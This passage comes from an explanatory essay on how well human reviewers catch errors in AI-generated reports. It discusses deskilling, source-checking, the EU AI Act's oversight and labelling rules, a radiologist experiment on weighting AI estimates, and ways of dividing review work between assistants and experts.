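Reviewing may also erode the skill it depends on. If that skill fell by about a fifth, as it may have among doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies, the reviewer in the example would catch 47 percent of errors instead of 60, leaving 1.05 errors in each of the old model's reports. The risk may be greater for people who have never written such reports. A trainee lawyer who only reviews AI drafts may never acquire the knowledge that senior lawyers built up by drafting and now use to review.

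Checking a text against its source, rather than against memory, can reveal errors that contradict nothing an expert knows, such as the invented splint in Seoul. When the source is at hand, catching errors depends mostly on whether the reader checks it, and someone without specialist training can often do so. Two people who check the source are also less likely to make the same mistake than two who rely on the same education.

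The rarity of errors may matter less when readers have to write down the source's figure beside each claim, because they then have something to do on every line. A reader who only has to object when something seems wrong may go for hours without doing anything.

Checking a report against its source won't catch every error. The source may be wrong or out of date, or it may support each sentence of the report but not the conclusion. If the report omits something, the reader has no claim to look up. A reviewer needs to understand the subject to catch these problems.

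### What the rules ask of human reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, names automation bias. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on its output. Providers must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

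Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to keep human overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That is a modest aim, given how little general warnings did in the experiments on repeated statements. The article doesn't set the share of errors overseers must catch or require anyone to measure it, whereas Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate the AI system is. A regulator could still argue that nobody can show oversight is effective without testing it.

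*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the reviewer has had training and has a button to stop the system, but finding out whether she would press it at the right time requires an experiment.

Technical standards may fill part of this gap. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The public could comment on DIN's edition until 7 October 2026. Even if the final standard keeps the testing clause, a test for automation bias may measure whether people follow wrong recommendations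 but not whether they notice a wrong word in a paragraph.

These duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out.

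Article 14 sets a number of reviewers in one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation prevents one reviewer from simply following the other, and the draft standard has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent. But two people who look at the same pair of photographs may be misled by the same resemblance.

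A tool that drafts ordinary reports is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 14 doesn't cover it. Article 50 is more relevant, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

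In these guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as something close to expert review. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge of the subject, deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spell-check, a cursory approval or an automated review isn't enough. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off.

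This definition is probably stricter than the one many organisations use, but it still covers what the reviewer does, not how many errors she finds. If a reviewer meets every condition and catches 60 percent of the errors, the report in the example is published with 0.8 errors on average and no label. Readers lose little protection without the label, since it would only have shown how the text was produced. But the exemption makes sense only if human review is at least as useful to readers as the label.

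Regulators ask for detection rates when a machine works alone. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The developers tested it on 900 people against targets they had agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. It detected the disease in 87.2 percent of the people who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't. Neither Article 14 nor Article 50 requires comparable figures for the people who check AI output.

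### Keeping the expert or dividing the work

The main argument for expert review is that non-experts can't detect some errors. A lay reader wouldn't know that an INR target belongs with warfarin, and a search for "INR between 2 and 3" would only confirm that the target exists. Experts can also add information the AI system lacks, such as what a patient said on the phone that morning. A specialist who misses a third of the errors in her field is still far more useful on such points than a careful reader who can't recognise any.

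The Article 50 exemption also requires a named person, office or company to hold legal responsibility for the publication, with contact details that readers can find. People harmed by an error then have someone to complain to, and the organisation has a reason to correct its process.

Making reviewers responsible for a text doesn't make them better at finding its errors. Signing their reports didn't help the peer reviewers in Godlee's trial catch more errors. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve each AI-drafted note is in this position. Holding her responsible is fair only if she has the time to check the notes and the authority to reject them.

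#### Radiologists and the AI's opinion

The case for dividing the work rests largely on an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had them read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Some readings came with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

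Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to them, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy. The radiologists spent 2.8 minutes on an average case and took about 4 percent longer with the AI's help. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to these results.

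To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. In simplified form, the model is

final estimate = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own estimate)

where everything is on a logarithmic scale of odds. A radiologist who used both perfectly would have a b and a d of 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. If the AI's estimate should have made a condition ten times as likely in terms of odds, the typical radiologist treated it as making the condition less than twice as likely.

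Giving an AI's estimates too little weight is the opposite of automation bias. It resembles what happened in the trial where doctors with access to GPT-4 scored far below the model on its own. But underweighting alone can't explain why the AI's estimates sometimes made radiologists perform worse, because a radiologist who moves partway in the right direction still improves.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a striking shadow and thinks pneumonia is likely, and the AI puts the probability at 30 percent. That is higher than for most patients, so taken alone it seems to support her. But 30 percent is low for an image with that shadow, so it should make her less sure. In 22.5 percent of the readings analysed, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have adjusted in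 the wrong direction, and in these cases the AI's estimates made the readings worse.

If two reviewers with the same training both approve a report, the second approval should reassure an editor much less than the first.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray. If missing a condition costs less than about $100, the AI should handle nearly every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the cases, but never much more than half, and mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The division that minimised harmful decisions also saved almost half of the $10 cost of a radiologist's reading. They found that far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgement, so better training could change how cases should be divided.

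These results have limits. The researchers defined a correct answer as the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. An error that all five shared would count as correct, so the study may overstate the accuracy of readers with similar training. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with its help.

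The Swedish mammography trial supports a different way of dividing the work. The AI's risk score decided whether one radiologist or two would read each woman's images, and the radiologists could see what the AI had marked. Sánchez reports that this cut the reading workload by 44 percent while the radiologists found more cancers, and that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than with standard reading. These results came from real practice and from cancers that doctors had confirmed, so we can't conclude from Agarwal's experiment that experts should never see the AI's opinion. The AI may have helped most by sending the second radiologist to the images most likely to show cancer.

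#### Dividing a written report

Deciding which paragraphs need an expert is harder than deciding which X-rays do. The chest X-ray model attached a probability to each condition, but errors in a written draft are usually worded as confidently as its true claims, so there may be no reliable score to base the decision on.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by dividing the claims by type. Suppose that 30 of the example's 40 claims are names, figures and quotations that someone can check against a source, and the other ten need professional judgment. If the errors are spread evenly, the first group contains 1.5 and the second 0.5. An assistant who catches 90 percent of the errors in the first group leaves 0.15. An expert who spends all her time on the second group might catch 70 percent of its errors, also leaving 0.15. The total of 0.3 is slightly lower than two independent experts would leave,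 and far lower than two who tend to miss the same things would leave.

If the assistant catches fewer than about 57 percent of the errors in his group, the divided review does worse than one expert reading everything. He might fall that low by skimming, or by checking figures against a summary that the same AI system wrote.

Some errors also fall between the two groups. In the cardiologist's summary, the patient's record may confirm that he takes apixaban, and a guideline may confirm that an INR between 2 and 3 is a standard target. The error is applying that target to apixaban. So the expert still has to read the whole summary after the assistant has checked its parts. His check could leave her freer to think about how the details fit together, or she could assume that no errors are left. An organisation could test which happens by planting a few errors of this kind.
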